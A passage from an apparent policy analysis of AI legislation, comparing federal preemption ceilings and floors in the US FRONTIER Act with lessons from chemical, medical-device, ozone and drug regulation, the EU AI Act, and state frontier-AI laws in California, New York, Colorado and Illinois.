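After three years, the stronger federal law with a ceiling is well ahead of having no federal law, but it loses that lead in the seventh year. The weaker law with a ceiling is behind by the third year, although it also improves on what states require today. Both laws look worse if AI grows more dangerous, because later years should then count for more, and better if states are less likely to pass strong laws.

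A ceiling that expires with the federal duties after three years could produce a higher or lower total than no federal law. If states use those years to prepare and have stronger laws ready as soon as they would have without the ceiling, the federal law worth 4 brings the seven-year total to 31.4. If state politicians drop the subject and have to start again in the fourth year, crowding out continues after the ceiling expires and the total is 25.1, lower than with no federal law.

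The July bill would give large developers up to a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. If a law's ceiling on state rules took effect immediately but its duties began a year later, developers could spend that year under weaker rules than before. Drafters can prevent this by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

### The floor proposed in November

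After the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, Trahan released a new summary of the bill on 19 November. The bill would now set a federal minimum instead of a limit on state rules, so more protective state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require developers to disclose and audit their use of AI systems to build other AI systems. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

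Courts would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. For example, a state might require developers to publish test results that the federal act lets them withhold for security reasons. Publication would inform the public, but it could also help someone steal or misuse the model. An act that lists the kinds of stricter duties states may impose would leave less room for dispute than one that uses a general phrase such as "more protective."

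A floor would remove what the industry wanted from the bargain, because companies would face new federal duties and could still face stricter ones in any state. Frontier developers might accept this if they expect strict state laws anyway and want the federal act to bind their rivals, but trade groups like CCIA have much less reason to. Republican votes may also be harder to find, and the president, who has spent a year trying to stop state AI laws, could veto the bill.

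Trahan had not released the full text of the new version by the end of November. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the July bill went to two House committees the day she and Obernolte introduced it, and in September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), published on 1 December, Trahan argues that her party can't wait until the next presidential election to act.

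The elections also gave anyone who wants strict rules more to lose from a ceiling. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. If those states are now more likely to pass strong AI laws, a ceiling would block more of those laws. The advocate might still accept a narrow ceiling for a few years if the president insisted on one and the federal duties included the testing she wants. If the bill requires only transparency, she should insist on a floor.

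## Why low standards persist after enactment

Even if the advocate gets her floor, many states won't go beyond it, and people there will depend on Congress to raise it as AI becomes more powerful. Congress can leave a weak law alone for decades. In the agenda-setter model, it does so because the law is already close to what a veto player wants. Other causes are how legislators write the law and what companies do once it is in force.

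*Grandfathering* exempts products or firms that were already on the market when a rule took effect. Legislators accept it because customers rely on existing products and the companies that sell them would otherwise fight the bill. But it makes old products cheaper to sell than new ones. If only new products need a $1 million safety test, a company has a reason to keep selling an old product even when it knows how to make a safer one.

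The *burden of proof* matters most when nobody knows whether a product is dangerous. An untested product stays off the market if the company has to show that it is safe, but stays on if the regulator has to show that it is dangerous. A regulator that needs evidence of danger before it can demand a test may never be able to demand one.

Money already spent on compliance can also make a weak law harder to replace, mainly when the stricter law requires different work rather than more of the same. Suppose a developer would have to spend $10 million to comply with a transparency law, or $30 million to comply with a testing law. While Congress is choosing between the two, the testing law would cost the developer $20 million more. Once the developer has spent $10 million on the transparency law, the testing law would cost another $30 million if none of the earlier work carries over, so the developer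 would probably fight it harder. If all the earlier work carries over, the testing law would still cost only $20 million more.

In *approval by comparison*, a regulator lets a product onto the market because it is about as safe as an earlier one. This saves a lot of time, but it makes the earlier product the standard, even if no one checked that it was safe.

### The Toxic Substances Control Act

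The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict industrial chemicals, but it grandfathered existing chemicals and placed a heavy burden of proof on the agency. Stephenson (2009), then a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the results to a House subcommittee in *Chemical Regulation*.

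About 62,000 chemicals were already in commercial use when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. Companies could keep selling them without a review, and the act set no deadline for the EPA to examine them. Thirty years later, they still made up about three-quarters of the agency's chemical inventory.

To make a company test one of these chemicals, the EPA had to find that the existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were substantially exposed. Then it had to write a rule, which took between two and ten years. GAO's *EPA's Chemical Testing Program* reported in 1991 that the agency had received test results for only 22 chemicals. By 2009 the EPA had required tests for about 200. At that rate, testing the original 62,000 would have taken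 some 10,000 years, though many of them presumably never needed testing.

Companies had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but they didn't have to test it first. About 85 per cent of the notices contained no health or safety data, so the agency estimated each new chemical's danger from what it knew about chemicals with similar molecular structures.

Restricting an existing chemical was harder still. The EPA had to show that the risk was unreasonable after weighing it against the chemical's benefits, and then choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. If a warning label was enough, the agency could not ban the chemical. It also had to support these findings with "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than courts normally apply to federal rules.

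The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how much evidence the Toxic Substances Control Act could require. The agency spent ten years on the work, reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that no level of exposure was safe. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. The EPA hadn't calculated what weaker measures would achieve, because it thought none of them could make asbestos safe. The court held that it should have started with the least burdensome option and worked upwards, comparing the costs and benefits of each. GAO told Congress soon afterwards that the EPA had been unable to show the court that it had evaluated the risks, so flaws in the agency's analysis, as well as the act, may explain the loss.

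The EPA completed no restrictions on existing chemicals under the same powers between the ruling and Stephenson's testimony. It had completed only five since 1976. Meanwhile, the European Union banned nearly all asbestos products, and from 2007 it began making chemical companies show that their products were safe.

Congress reformed the Toxic Substances Control Act in June 2016, 40 years after passing it. The EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome measure, and it must decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs. It can order tests without first writing a rule. The reform also set deadlines for the agency, including one to have at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way by the end of 2019. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile asbestos, the only kind that companies still imported, although it gave some users up to 12 years to stop.

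Existing chemicals still stay on the market under the reform until the EPA acts against them, so the burden of proof is lighter but remains with the EPA rather than the companies. Twenty evaluations is also few for an inventory of more than 80,000 chemicals.

The 1976 act shows how a regulator can have the legal power to ban a product but almost never be able to use that power. This doesn't prove that the act displaced a better one. Congress had been considering a chemicals law since 1971, and without this version it might have passed nothing for years.

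American AI law could develop the same weakness. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the government would also bear the burden of proof when suspending a model. But the bill's audits and incident reports would give the Secretary a kind of evidence that the EPA rarely had, which is a good reason to take such reporting duties seriously.

### How medical devices inherit an old standard

Congress began requiring safety reviews for medical devices in 1976. A new kind of high-risk device needs premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. But devices already on sale could stay on the market, and a manufacturer could sell a new device by showing the FDA that it was "substantially equivalent" to one of them. This route is called 510(k), after the section of the law that requires manufacturers to notify the FDA.

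A device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use as an earlier device, called the predicate, and the same technological characteristics. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions about safety. Once the FDA clears a device, that device can serve as the predicate for the next one.

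Suppose a hip implant on sale in 1976 fails in 10 per cent of patients within ten years, though nobody has measured this, and that by 2000 the best implants fail in only 4 per cent. A manufacturer can still get a new implant with a 10 per cent failure rate cleared, because it is compared with the old implant and not with the best one available. A chain of these comparisons can also let devices get worse. Suppose each new implant fails in one percentage point more patients than its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with, and laboratory tests can't detect a difference that small. After five clearances the failure rate is 15 per cent, although each new implant was judged equivalent to its predicate.

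Something like this happened with the ASR XL, a metal hip implant that the FDA cleared in 2008 without requiring a clinical trial. In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predicates, the earlier devices used to justify clearance, back through 95 devices and more than five decades to metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned. DePuy, the manufacturer, recalled the ASR XL in 2010 after British data showed that about 13 per cent of patients needed another operation within five years.

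The usual defence of 510(k) is that most new devices differ only slightly from old ones. A clinical trial for a syringe with a slightly different grip would waste money and delay a useful product. The Supreme Court noted in 1996 that the FDA took about 20 hours on average to review a 510(k) submission and 1,200 hours to review an application for premarket approval. If every device needed premarket approval, the agency would have to hire far more reviewers or make patients wait longer.

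The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, to examine the 510(k) route. Its 2011 report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, concluded that 510(k) could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as the legal standard was equivalence to an earlier device, or predicate. Most of the original predicates had never gone through such a test. The committee did not claim that the devices on sale were generally unsafe, because it lacked the data to tell. It recommended that the FDA spend the money on designing a replacement instead of trying to repair 510(k).

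The FDA rejected that advice but has made smaller changes. In 2016 it began requiring full approval for metal-on-metal hip implants, a type that predated the 1976 law and that it had classified as high-risk decades earlier. In 2018 it reported that almost a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old. It has since let manufacturers of some familiar devices meet performance targets instead of making a direct comparison with a predicate. It has also drafted non-binding guidance on choosing better predicates. Equivalence remains the legal test, and the great majority of AI-enabled medical devices on the American market have come through 510(k).

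### Existing systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has its own grandfathering rules in Article 111, which vary a lot. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended some of them. The table shows how the rules now treat products that were on the market before each duty began. "High-risk" is the act's term for AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, or as safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices.

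| Product | On the market before | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| System that generates images, audio, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Mark its output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk system in an area such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk system in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
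| High-risk system meant for public authorities | Whichever of the two dates above applies | Comply by 2 August 2030 |

The rule for general-purpose models only postpones compliance until August 2027, and most models from before August 2025 will be obsolete by then. The rule for high-risk systems is closer to the American treatment of old chemicals, because it has no end date for private buyers. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline can go on selling identical units without additional obligations or certification.

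Suppose one company sells its first copy of a hiring system in November 2027, and a rival releases a similar system in January 2028. The rival has to manage risks, keep technical records and arrange human oversight. The first company can sell its system to private employers for years without meeting those requirements. Redesigning the system to make it fairer may end the exemption, so the company has a reason to leave it as it is.

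Such exemptions will probably fade faster for AI than for chemicals, because companies often rebuild AI products around newer models, while benzene has the same structure as it did in 1976. How fast they fade depends on what regulators and courts count as a significant change. If a company can replace the underlying model and call the design unchanged, the exemption could last as long as the company keeps selling the product under the same name.

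The Omnibus also gave companies more time to qualify for the exemption. Under the original Article 111, reproduced on the law firm site activeMind.legal, only high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026 were exempt. The new deadline is 16 months later for hiring and similar uses, and two years later for regulated products. Postponing the duty can therefore permanently exempt products that reach the market during the delay.

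The official reason for the delay is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready, so companies would have paid more to comply with duties they couldn't interpret. This is a fair objection to enforcing the rules in August 2026, but a weaker argument for extending the exemption, since legislators could have given existing systems a fixed compliance date, as they did for general-purpose models.

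The same Omnibus made the AI Act stricter elsewhere. From December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Union added this ban less than two years after the act entered into force, so reopening a law doesn't always weaken it.

### The legal weight of the Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties in the European Union since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed.

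The Code has less legal force than its prominence suggests. The European Commission states in its guidance that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps companies meet duties already in the act. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and notes that they don't create a presumption of conformity, which would oblige officials to treat a signatory as compliant unless they could show otherwise. It also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act.

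A code can become the working standard without legal force. According to the European Commission (2025), officials will concentrate on whether signatories follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and may have to compare their own measures with the code's and explain any differences. Signatories that meet the code's requirements therefore have little regulatory reason to do more.

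Officials will review the Code at least every two years, which should help keep it up to date. However, they can only invite signatories to sign a new version, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. If the next version is much stricter, some companies may refuse to sign it and try to prove compliance in their own way. The drafters know this, so they may propose weaker requirements.

The Code also contains a form of approval by comparison. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories don't have to publish summaries of their safety work for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than another. Such a model can also skip independent outside evaluation. The comparison model must either have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. Some comparison models may therefore never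 have gone through that assessment, much like the devices on sale in 1976.

The drafters placed two conditions on this exception that Congress did not place on 510(k). The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, and there must be no good reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A developer's most powerful model yet will usually fail the first condition, so the exception should matter mostly for smaller models, unless the tests miss a dangerous new ability.

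### Colorado's replaced law

Legislators can also lower a standard after enacting it, as Colorado's did. In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or health care. Two years later the legislature repealed and replaced it. The table draws on summaries by three law firms: Shook, Hardy & Bacon (*Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*), ArentFox Schiff (*Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*) and Alston & Bird (2026).

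| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems | Tell people when such a system helps to make an important decision about them |
| Impact assessments | Every year | None |
| Risk-management programme | Required | Not required |
| Small businesses that use AI | Exempt from some duties | No exemption |
| Detailed rules from the attorney general | Optional | Mandatory |
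| Start date | 30 June 2026, after a delay | 1 January 2027 |

The new law is weaker where it matters most, because a company no longer has to look for discrimination before it uses a system. Someone who is turned down for a job or loan must still get a plain explanation within 30 days, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026). People can also ask to correct wrong data and to have a human review the decision.

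The causes that keep weak laws in place did little to protect the 2024 law. It never took effect, so companies had made few permanent changes to comply, and nobody had received a notice or had an unfair decision corrected because of it. The burden also fell on businesses, which gave them reason to want it changed. Europe's high-risk duties were in a similar position. The Omnibus entered into force six days before most of them were due to begin, but it left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which companies had already been following for a year. This difference may be partly because the Code of Practice was ready, while companies with high-risk systems had no finished standards to follow.

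### Who defended each law and who attacked it

Chemical manufacturers had little reason to attack the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act while it let them keep selling untested products. EPA officials, GAO and environmental groups pressed for change for years without success. By 2009 California had restricted phthalates in toys and formaldehyde in pressed wood, and other states were writing their own rules. The manufacturers' trade association then came to support a federal reform, which also limited how states could regulate chemicals the EPA had already addressed. The law was probably easier to strengthen once its main beneficiaries had something to gain from a new one. State rules helped create that incentive, which gives advocates another reason to resist federal limits on them.

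In the dispute over 510(k), the device industry and the FDA were on the same side. Manufacturers wanted to keep a fast, familiar route to market, and the FDA would have had to run a much slower replacement with limited staff. The Institute of Medicine and patient-safety researchers had evidence that was stronger than their political support. Few patients are injured by an implant in any one year, and they often don't know how the FDA cleared it.

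In Europe, more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Digital rights groups opposed reopening the Act. The trade group CCIA objected even to the voluntary Code of Practice, calling the final version a "disproportionate burden" on AI providers, as IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) reports.

Colorado's original law had few powerful supporters. Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement* notes that even Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it, joined businesses in objecting very soon after it passed. In April 2026 a judge in the xAI case paused enforcement with the state's agreement, according to Colorado Politics' *Updated AI regulation bill clears Colorado House and Senate* (2026). The replacement then passed both chambers within a week of its introduction. The law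 firm Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), links the repeal to federal preemption efforts and to the European delay. But the European agreement came only that May, so it can't have started a process that had been going on for months.

The most telling evidence is that supporters of the original law backed its replacement. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both laws and described the first as "pretty aggressive" in an interview with CBS News (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado testified for the replacement (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). These supporters may have come to think the replacement was better policy, or may have feared that a court or Congress would leave them with nothing.

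Companies can come to defend a strict rule once they have paid to comply with it. In 2011, the EPA ordered coal-fired power plants to cut their mercury emissions. When a later administration considered withdrawing the rule's legal basis, the utilities' trade associations asked it in 2018 to keep the limits because their members had already spent about $18 billion to comply. Colorado's law did not last long enough to gain such support.

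A strict AI law will be most vulnerable between its passage and the day its duties begin. If the law requires testing, starting after six months instead of two years would give opponents less time to undo the requirement, provided the testers are ready. Once testing begins, the companies that do it will depend on the law for income and will have reason to defend it. A transparency act creates much less work of this kind, so fewer businesses will defend it if Congress tries to weaken it.

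## When weak first rules were followed by stronger ones

Some weak laws have led to much stronger ones, partly because passing a law changes the politics around it. Political scientists call this *policy feedback*. A law can create an agency, a body of data or a group of companies with something to gain, and all of these affect what legislators do next. Feedback can also keep a weak law in place, as it did with medical devices.

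If Congress passes the transparency bill, for example, a federal office will have to hire people who understand incident reports from frontier developers. Those people could later draft a testing rule and use the reports to argue for it. Developers will already have the records and internal checks that outside testers would want to see, so testing would be cheaper to add. Some developers may also want their rivals bound by the same rule.

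American pensions show both helpful and harmful feedback. After Congress created Social Security in 1935, the officials who ran it argued for decades for its expansion and lobbied for new programmes such as Medicare, which Congress passed in 1965. An earlier pension programme, for Union veterans of the Civil War, grew until the bureau that ran it was one of the largest in the federal government. But politicians used those pensions to reward their supporters, and the political scientist Theda Skocpol argues that this reduced the momentum for general old-age pensions. A programme can therefore keep growing while it holds back a better one. An AI reporting office could likewise spend years asking for more reports without ever asking for testing.

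### Sequencing in climate policy

Climate researchers have studied whether governments can plan this kind of progress. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner's *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* points out that leaders in climate policy, such as California and the European Union, mostly started by supporting particular clean technologies rather than with a carbon price, which many economists think is the cheapest way to cut emissions. That support made the technologies cheaper and created companies that wanted further emissions cuts. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) uses the political scientist Nina Kelsey's term "green spiral" for the result, in which clean-energy companies grow, back stricter policies and then grow again.

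*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) describes four barriers to strict climate policy. The policy may cost too much, the people who would pay may block it, the government may lack the institutions to run it, or polluters may move to places with laxer rules. In the paper's model, policy can be only as strict as the tightest barrier allows.

In AI, then, a weak law helps only if it loosens the barrier that currently sets the limit. On the 0-to-10 scale of strictness used earlier, suppose that opposition from developers rules out anything above 4, and a shortage of qualified testers rules out anything above 5. A weak law that trains more testers changes nothing at first, because the developers still block anything above 4. If the law instead wins the developers over, the limit rises only to 5 because there are still too few testers, so getting to 8 requires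 progress on both.

Germany's support for solar power is one of the better examples of sequencing. From 2000, a German law guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a fixed price for years, at a time when solar power needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour. The guaranteed market gave manufacturers time to learn, and renewable power eventually cost little more than power from fossil fuels. Germany raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 20 to 30 per cent, and later added a target of at least 80 per cent by 2050. California also raised its targets as costs fell. When opponents tried to undo its climate law with a 2010 ballot initiative, the state's green businesses helped to defend it.

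The German policy also became expensive. The electricity bill surcharge that paid for it rose by almost half between 2012 and 2013, and the government had to redesign the scheme after public criticism. By 2016 more than 2,100 companies had at least partial exemptions from the surcharge. Pahle and colleagues, like Meckling and colleagues, warn that subsidies are hard to withdraw and that a flawed first policy can lock a country into a bad path.

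To claim that one policy prepared the way for a stricter one, a researcher must identify a barrier, explain how the first policy helped to overcome it, and show that the stricter policy followed as a result. Pahle and colleagues admit that this is very hard to do rigorously. The example of falling solar costs meets these requirements fairly well, although by 2017 world markets were driving most of the fall, so Germany was only partly responsible for it.

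One weakness in the comparison with AI is that stricter testing doesn't increase a frontier developer's sales the way stricter climate policy increases a solar company's. The companies that sell tests would benefit most clearly from an AI testing law, but in 2026 they are small compared with the developers.

### The ozone treaties

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Companies used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1978 the United States banned them in most spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps.

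These bans may have eased the pressure for wider rules. Spray cans had accounted for about half of American CFC use and were the use most people knew about. When the EPA proposed limits on other uses in 1980, companies organised against the proposal and the agency dropped it. World production of the two main CFCs fell after 1974 but was back near its earlier peak by the late 1980s.

However, estimates of ozone loss also fell in those years. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. By 1984 its estimate was between 2 and 4 per cent. The lower estimates could explain the loss of interest even if the spray-can bans had reassured nobody.

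The early rules also made the first treaty negotiations harder. The countries that had banned CFC spray cans wanted everyone else to do the same. The European Community had capped its CFC production capacity well above what it was using, and it wanted everyone to adopt a similar cap. The two sides couldn't agree, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no limits on CFCs. It committed its members to research and sharing data, and the conference asked the United Nations to organise talks on a binding agreement, if possible by 1987.

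Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. American CFC manufacturers also faced a legal threat at home. In 1977 Congress had told the EPA to regulate substances that it could reasonably expect to harm the stratosphere, and an environmental group had sued the agency for failing to do so. Rules that applied only in the United States would have put these companies at a disadvantage, and in September 1986 their alliance supported an international limit.

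The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. This was weak, since the EPA had estimated that just stopping CFC levels in the atmosphere from rising would take a cut of about 85 per cent. But the negotiators had made the protocol fairly easy to strengthen. Scientists would review the evidence at least every four years. Members could then order deeper cuts in the listed chemicals by a two-thirds majority, as long as that majority accounted for at least half of the members' CFC use. Those cuts would bind every member without a new round of ratification. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

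Within weeks of the signing, researchers had strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing the Antarctic ozone losses. In March 1988 an international panel reported losses over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. In London in June 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries, after which China and India joined.

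The ozone case does well on Pahle and colleagues' test. One barrier was the lack of substitutes for CFCs, and DuPont had cut back its search for them in the early 1980s. A treaty that would halve the supply of CFCs guaranteed customers for substitutes. Companies that invested in them then had some reason to want a full phase-out and much less reason to resist one.

We can't be sure what would have happened without the weak treaties. The evidence of 1987 and 1988 was alarming enough that governments would probably have acted anyway. But they would have had to start from scratch, and they had needed more than three years of talks to agree on the Vienna Convention, which required no cuts. So the weak treaties probably brought the phase-out forward by several years. They also don't seem to have displaced anything stronger, because the European Community wouldn't have accepted a phase-out in 1985.

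### American medicines law and the role of disasters

The United States strengthened its medicines law much more slowly. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned the interstate sale of mislabelled or adulterated medicines and required labels to disclose ingredients such as alcohol, opium and cocaine. It did not require anyone to test a medicine. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress banned such claims the following year, but only where the government could prove intent to defraud.

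The act probably gave some buyers false confidence. Manufacturers printed "Guaranteed under the Food and Drugs Act" on their labels, and many people took this to mean that the government had approved the product. Officials eventually stopped the practice.

But the act also gave the government a staff of inspectors and chemists, who later became the FDA. By 1933 the FDA wanted a stronger law, and it put together an exhibition of dangerous or useless products that it had no power to remove from sale. Reporters called it the "Chamber of Horrors". Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill that June, and for the next four years Congress failed to pass it.

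In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and nobody had tested the mixture for safety. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA sent out almost all its inspectors and recovered most of the 240 gallons. The agency could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds to seize it.

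Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. A company now had to send the FDA evidence that a new medicine was safe, and could sell it after 60 days if the agency raised no objection. Copeland's original bill had not included this requirement, so the disaster changed the law's content as well as its timing. The 1906 act contributed the agency, which had spent years working on a replacement law before it investigated the deaths and explained the gap in the existing law to Congress.

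The next change followed a similar course. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly about high prices. His bill also required companies to prove that their medicines worked. By June 1962 his colleagues had weakened it badly. In July the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market. Doctors in other countries had given the sedative to pregnant women, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. Congress passed a strengthened version of Kefauver's bill that October. From then on, companies needed FDA approval to sell a new medicine and had to show through well-controlled studies that it worked.

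The weak 1938 act had worked unusually well with thalidomide. Its 60-day limit favoured the manufacturer, but Frances Kelsey kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. But the act didn't stop the company from giving the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials, and some 20,000 patients took it.

The main requirement that Congress added in 1962, proof that a drug is effective, would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. Kefauver's bill happened to be ready when the public demanded action. An advocate with a finished testing bill could get it passed after an AI disaster in the same way, even if testing would not have prevented the disaster.

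The countries that suffered most from thalidomide did not act fastest, which suggests that the disaster was not the main cause of stronger drug laws. West Germany, where the drug injured several thousand babies, had passed a law in 1961 that made companies register new medicines but not prove them safe. Its parliament did not require proof of safety and effectiveness until 1976. In Britain, which had hundreds of victims, the government set up an expert committee in 1963 to review new medicines, and companies cooperated voluntarily. Parliament passed a licensing law in 1968.

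The United States had far fewer victims and passed a strong law within three months of the *Post*'s story. Its drug agency had 24 years of experience in reviewing medicines, and Congress was already considering a bill. Three countries are too few to show which of these mattered more, and Kefauver's hearings on prices might have produced a bill even without the 1938 act. Still, the comparison suggests that a disaster leads to more reform when officials already have some power over the industry. The 1906 and 1938 acts also seem to have helped bring about stronger law, though slowly, more than they took its place.

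### How frontier AI rules spread between states

American states often copy each other's laws, which can spread a weak standard or give the next state something to build on. Both happened with frontier AI in the year after California passed SB 53.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) adds that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she couldn't replace its text. She signed the original in December on condition that legislators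 amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

The table compares the two versions with the other state laws. The first four cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The New York entries come from Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the Illinois entries come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

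| Law | Who has the main duties | Outside audits | Incident reports | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | None | Within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE, original (New York) | Developers that spent over $5 million on one frontier model and over $100 million in total on computing | Yearly, according to Cooley | Within 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Amended version replaced it in March 2026 |
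| RAISE, amended (New York) | Same as SB 53 | None | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as SB 53 | Yearly | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| SB 813 (California) | State agency that designates expert AI auditors | Voluntary | None | Auditor can lose its designation | January 2027, with criteria due by January 2028 |
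| AB 1405 (California) | Auditors who check compliance with state AI law | No duty on developers | None | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | January 2029 |

New York is the best evidence so far that a weak AI law can displace a stronger one. The stricter bill had passed both houses, but the governor replaced most of it with text from California's weaker law, SB 53. She could use SB 53 as a compromise because another large state had adopted it and developers were already preparing to follow it. Without it, she would have had to write her own alternative or veto the bill.

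Without SB 53, Hochul might have either signed New York's original bill or vetoed it. Technology companies opposed the bill, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, when there was no weaker state law to copy. The amended act clearly took its wording from SB 53, but Hochul's reluctance probably accounts for much of the weakening. If she would otherwise have vetoed the bill, SB 53 helped New York get a law.

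The amended act also improves on California's in some ways. Developers must report an incident when they have reason to believe one has happened, while Route Fifty describes California's duty as applying only once one definitely has. New York's Department of Financial Services will also have a new frontier AI office, which developers will help fund. The office can write detailed rules and consider additional reporting requirements, a power SB 53 gives no California agency. But New York dropped the original bill's whistleblower protections, as Cooley notes, so its law is weaker than California's in that respect.

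Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the New York Assembly, said the result showed that SB 53 was "merely a first step" and not the ceiling that some in the industry claimed. He had an interest in calling the deal a success, but events in Illinois soon gave his claim some support.

Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, a little over nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as largely modelled on the California and New York laws, with an added requirement for yearly independent audits. Here the earlier laws look much more like stepping stones. Legislators could take most of the text from them and concentrate on the audit requirement. Developers were already writing safety frameworks for California, so the Illinois law mainly added the cost of having them audited.

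OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. Companies that already had to publish frameworks may have seen little harm in an audit, or may have wanted competitors with weaker safety programmes to face one. Legislators also had a much weaker option in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). This February bill would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

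The audits fall well short of what the advocate wants. An auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules, and assess its internal controls. The auditor does not have to test a model, and a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The penalties are also small. A developer that skipped three yearly audits would risk at most $7 million, which is less than half a per cent of three years' revenue for even the smallest company that must be audited.

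Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a designated federal law instead, but only if that law also requires independent audits at least roughly as strict. This keeps a weaker federal law from replacing Illinois's audits by that route, though Congress could still override SB 315 directly. The act also bars Illinois cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so they can't add stricter rules.

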